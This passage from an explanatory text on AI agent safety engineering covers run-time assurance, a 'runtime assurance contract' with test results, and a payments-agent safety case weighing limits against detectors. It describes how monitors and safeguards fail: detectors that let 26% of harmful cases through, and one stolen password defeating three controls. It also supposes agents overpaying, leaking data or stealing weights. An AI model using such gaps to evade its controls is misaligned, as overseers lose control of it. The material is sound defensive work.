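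Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2016), also warned in a presentation on LOPA's limitations that the method is poorly suited to complex systems, because their safeguards too often fail together. AI agents are an obvious example. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), a framework for estimating the risk from AI agents, treats several of its main factors as independent and leaves their correlations to future work. Its results, like those of the payments example, are better for finding the weakest safeguard than for predicting losses.

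### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Run-time assurance is a way to use a system that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller does the normal work, and a much simpler one takes over before the system reaches a state from which it can't recover. Engineers verify the simple controller and the rule for switching to it. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a wrong output from an AI model need not cause physical harm, because an independent safeguard can block it.

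Suppose an AI model drives a warehouse forklift at 2 metres per second. The simple controller takes half a second to react and can then slow the forklift by 1 metre per second every second. The forklift needs

2 × 0.5 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 3 metres

to stop, so the simple controller must start braking when an obstacle in its path is 3 metres away. This rule depends on detection, but only of distance and speed, and not of the model's intentions. If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as strong, the forklift needs 5 metres, so the engineers also have to justify their assumption about the floor.

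An agent that works with documents has no stopping distance. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, adapts the idea with a "runtime assurance contract", which lists the conditions an agent must meet before each important action. For example, its information must be up to date, the action must be within its permissions, and a qualified person must be available if the action requires review. If any condition fails or its status is unknown, the agent must not take the action. It can instead try again, hand the task to a person, wait or stop.

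The main rule is that a good result on one condition can't compensate for a failure on another. Many systems instead add up weighted warning signs and block the action if the total reaches a threshold. If three signs have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.6, no single sign can block an action, however serious it is. For yes-or-no signs, Zabolotnii proves that the two approaches always agree only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25, so that any one sign is enough to block the action.

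Zabolotnii compared the approaches on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent wanted to change a file. Half were harmless. The right response to the other 87 was to block 63 and send 24 to a person. The scoring system, using weights and a threshold that a vendor had published as an example, allowed 56 of the changes it should have blocked and all 24 it should have sent to a person. The contract allowed seven of the 87 at first, and none after Zabolotnii improved its detectors using the same cases. A scoring system with a well-chosen threshold did exactly as well.

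A tougher test used 124 new cases, written by an AI model that had seen only the policy and a description of the checks. The contract allowed 35 of the 79 harmful cases. After Zabolotnii excluded faults in the test and cases that the checks were not meant to cover, it still allowed 16 of 62, or 26%. The well-tuned scoring system allowed the same cases because it used the same detectors, and the contract's strict rule for handling warnings has no effect when the detectors give none.

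The contract also tracks changes, so an approval no longer counts if the file or the policy changes afterwards. It took the intended step in all 18 scripted scenarios, while a version without this tracking did so in 12. But in another test, a separately written system with the same features matched the contract on all 72 decisions. The benefit therefore seems to come from the features, which a company could build into ordinary software.

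### A safety case for the payments agent

A safety case has to start with a list of possible harms, and the gap in the company's first spending cap showed how easily people leave one out. *STPA & AI Control* (Mylius, 2025) recommends Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method used by aerospace engineers. After mapping who controls what, the engineers ask how each action could be unsafe: if nobody takes it, if taking it causes harm, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. For payments, the first question reveals that a genuine supplier might not get paid, a harm that a list of frauds would miss.

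The company now keeps at most €60,000 in the payment account. The finance manager compares the agent's payments with genuine orders before adding more money, so the timing of each check depends on spending instead of a weekly schedule. The table sets out the rest of the case.

| Harm | Main safeguard | Kind | Assumption | Evidence that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays out too much | €60,000 account and daily cap | Procedure | The agent has no other route to the money and can't change the limits | A test payment above the cap goes through |
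| The agent makes wrong payments within the limits | Comparison with orders before each top-up | Detection | The agent can't edit the orders, and misses are independent | More than 1% of planted errors survive two comparisons |
| The agent changes bank details alone | Six-step approval | Procedure | Nobody else can write to the supplier records | A change appears with no matching approval |
| The clerk approves a forged change | Phone call to a known number | Detection | The clerk makes the call, and the forger doesn't control the number | The clerk approves more than 10% of planted forgeries |
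| The agent sends data to outsiders | No internet connection | Procedure | The network settings match the design | A test program reaches the internet |
| The agent recommends a bad printer | €3,000 monthly printing budget | Procedure | Wasted money is the only serious harm | Late or faulty printing costs the company a customer |
| A safeguard blocks genuine payments | Supplier complaints and payment by hand | Detection | Someone reads complaints the same day | A supplier waits more than five days |

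The first two rows together support a claim that neither could support alone. The account limits the loss between comparisons to €60,000, and each comparison has a 90% chance of catching a theft. A theft through the agent's payments therefore has a 99% chance of ending before it costs more than €120,000.

Several rows share a weakness. An administrator might be able to raise the cap, edit the supplier records and change the network settings, so one stolen password could defeat three safeguards. The company could require two people to approve any of these changes and keep the passwords where the agent can't reach them.

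The last column lists the conditions under which the company should stop relying on the case. A new version of the agent would be a reason to repeat the tests in every row, since a more capable model might find a flaw in the payment service.

### Choosing between a limit and a detector

Four questions help decide which kind of safeguard the claim about a particular harm should rely on. The table applies them to harms from earlier examples.

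| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Attempts needed | Can a rule define it? | Cost of a wrong refusal | Better main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged change of bank details | For a few days | One | Mostly | A phone call | Limit |
| Theft of model weights | No | One | Yes | Slower data transfers | Limit |
| Slanted advice about suppliers | Usually | Many | No | No advice | Detection |
| Dangerous questions about biology | No | Often several | Rarely | Delayed medical research | Detection, with limits on who may ask |

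Reversibility matters most when the harm is large. Companies can tolerate imperfect detection of card fraud because they can refund the customer. For harms that nobody can repair, the average loss is a poor guide. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers usually combine a hazard's probability with its severity, but the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. A developer then needs to show that the model can't reach the outcome, or that several independent safeguards protect against it.

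Detection works best against harms that take many attempts. While it holds, a limit works as well on the first attempt as on later ones, but repeated attempts give a capable agent more chances to find a flaw in it.

A limit also needs a rule that software can check, which is possible for theft of weights but not for slanted advice. Both kinds of safeguard are weak against a harm that can be neither undone nor defined, such as a misleading safety study. The developer may then have to keep the agent off that task, or have people independently repeat the most important parts of its work.

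The cost of refusals can be estimated. If a wrong payment costs the company €5,000 and holding a genuine one costs €50, holding a payment is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong exceeds

50 ÷ (5,000 + 50) ≈ 1%

A payment to a new account may well exceed that figure, while a regular payment to Keller Print probably doesn't. So the company can hold every payment to a new account for a day and use a monitor for the rest.

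In a hospital, a refusal can do as much harm as a wrong action. Zabolotnii warns that failing closed can delay a patient's care, and requires each contract to name someone responsible for a safe fallback. If the agent can't confirm that a patient's medication list is up to date, it must not order the drug, but a doctor still has to be available to decide whether the patient needs it now.
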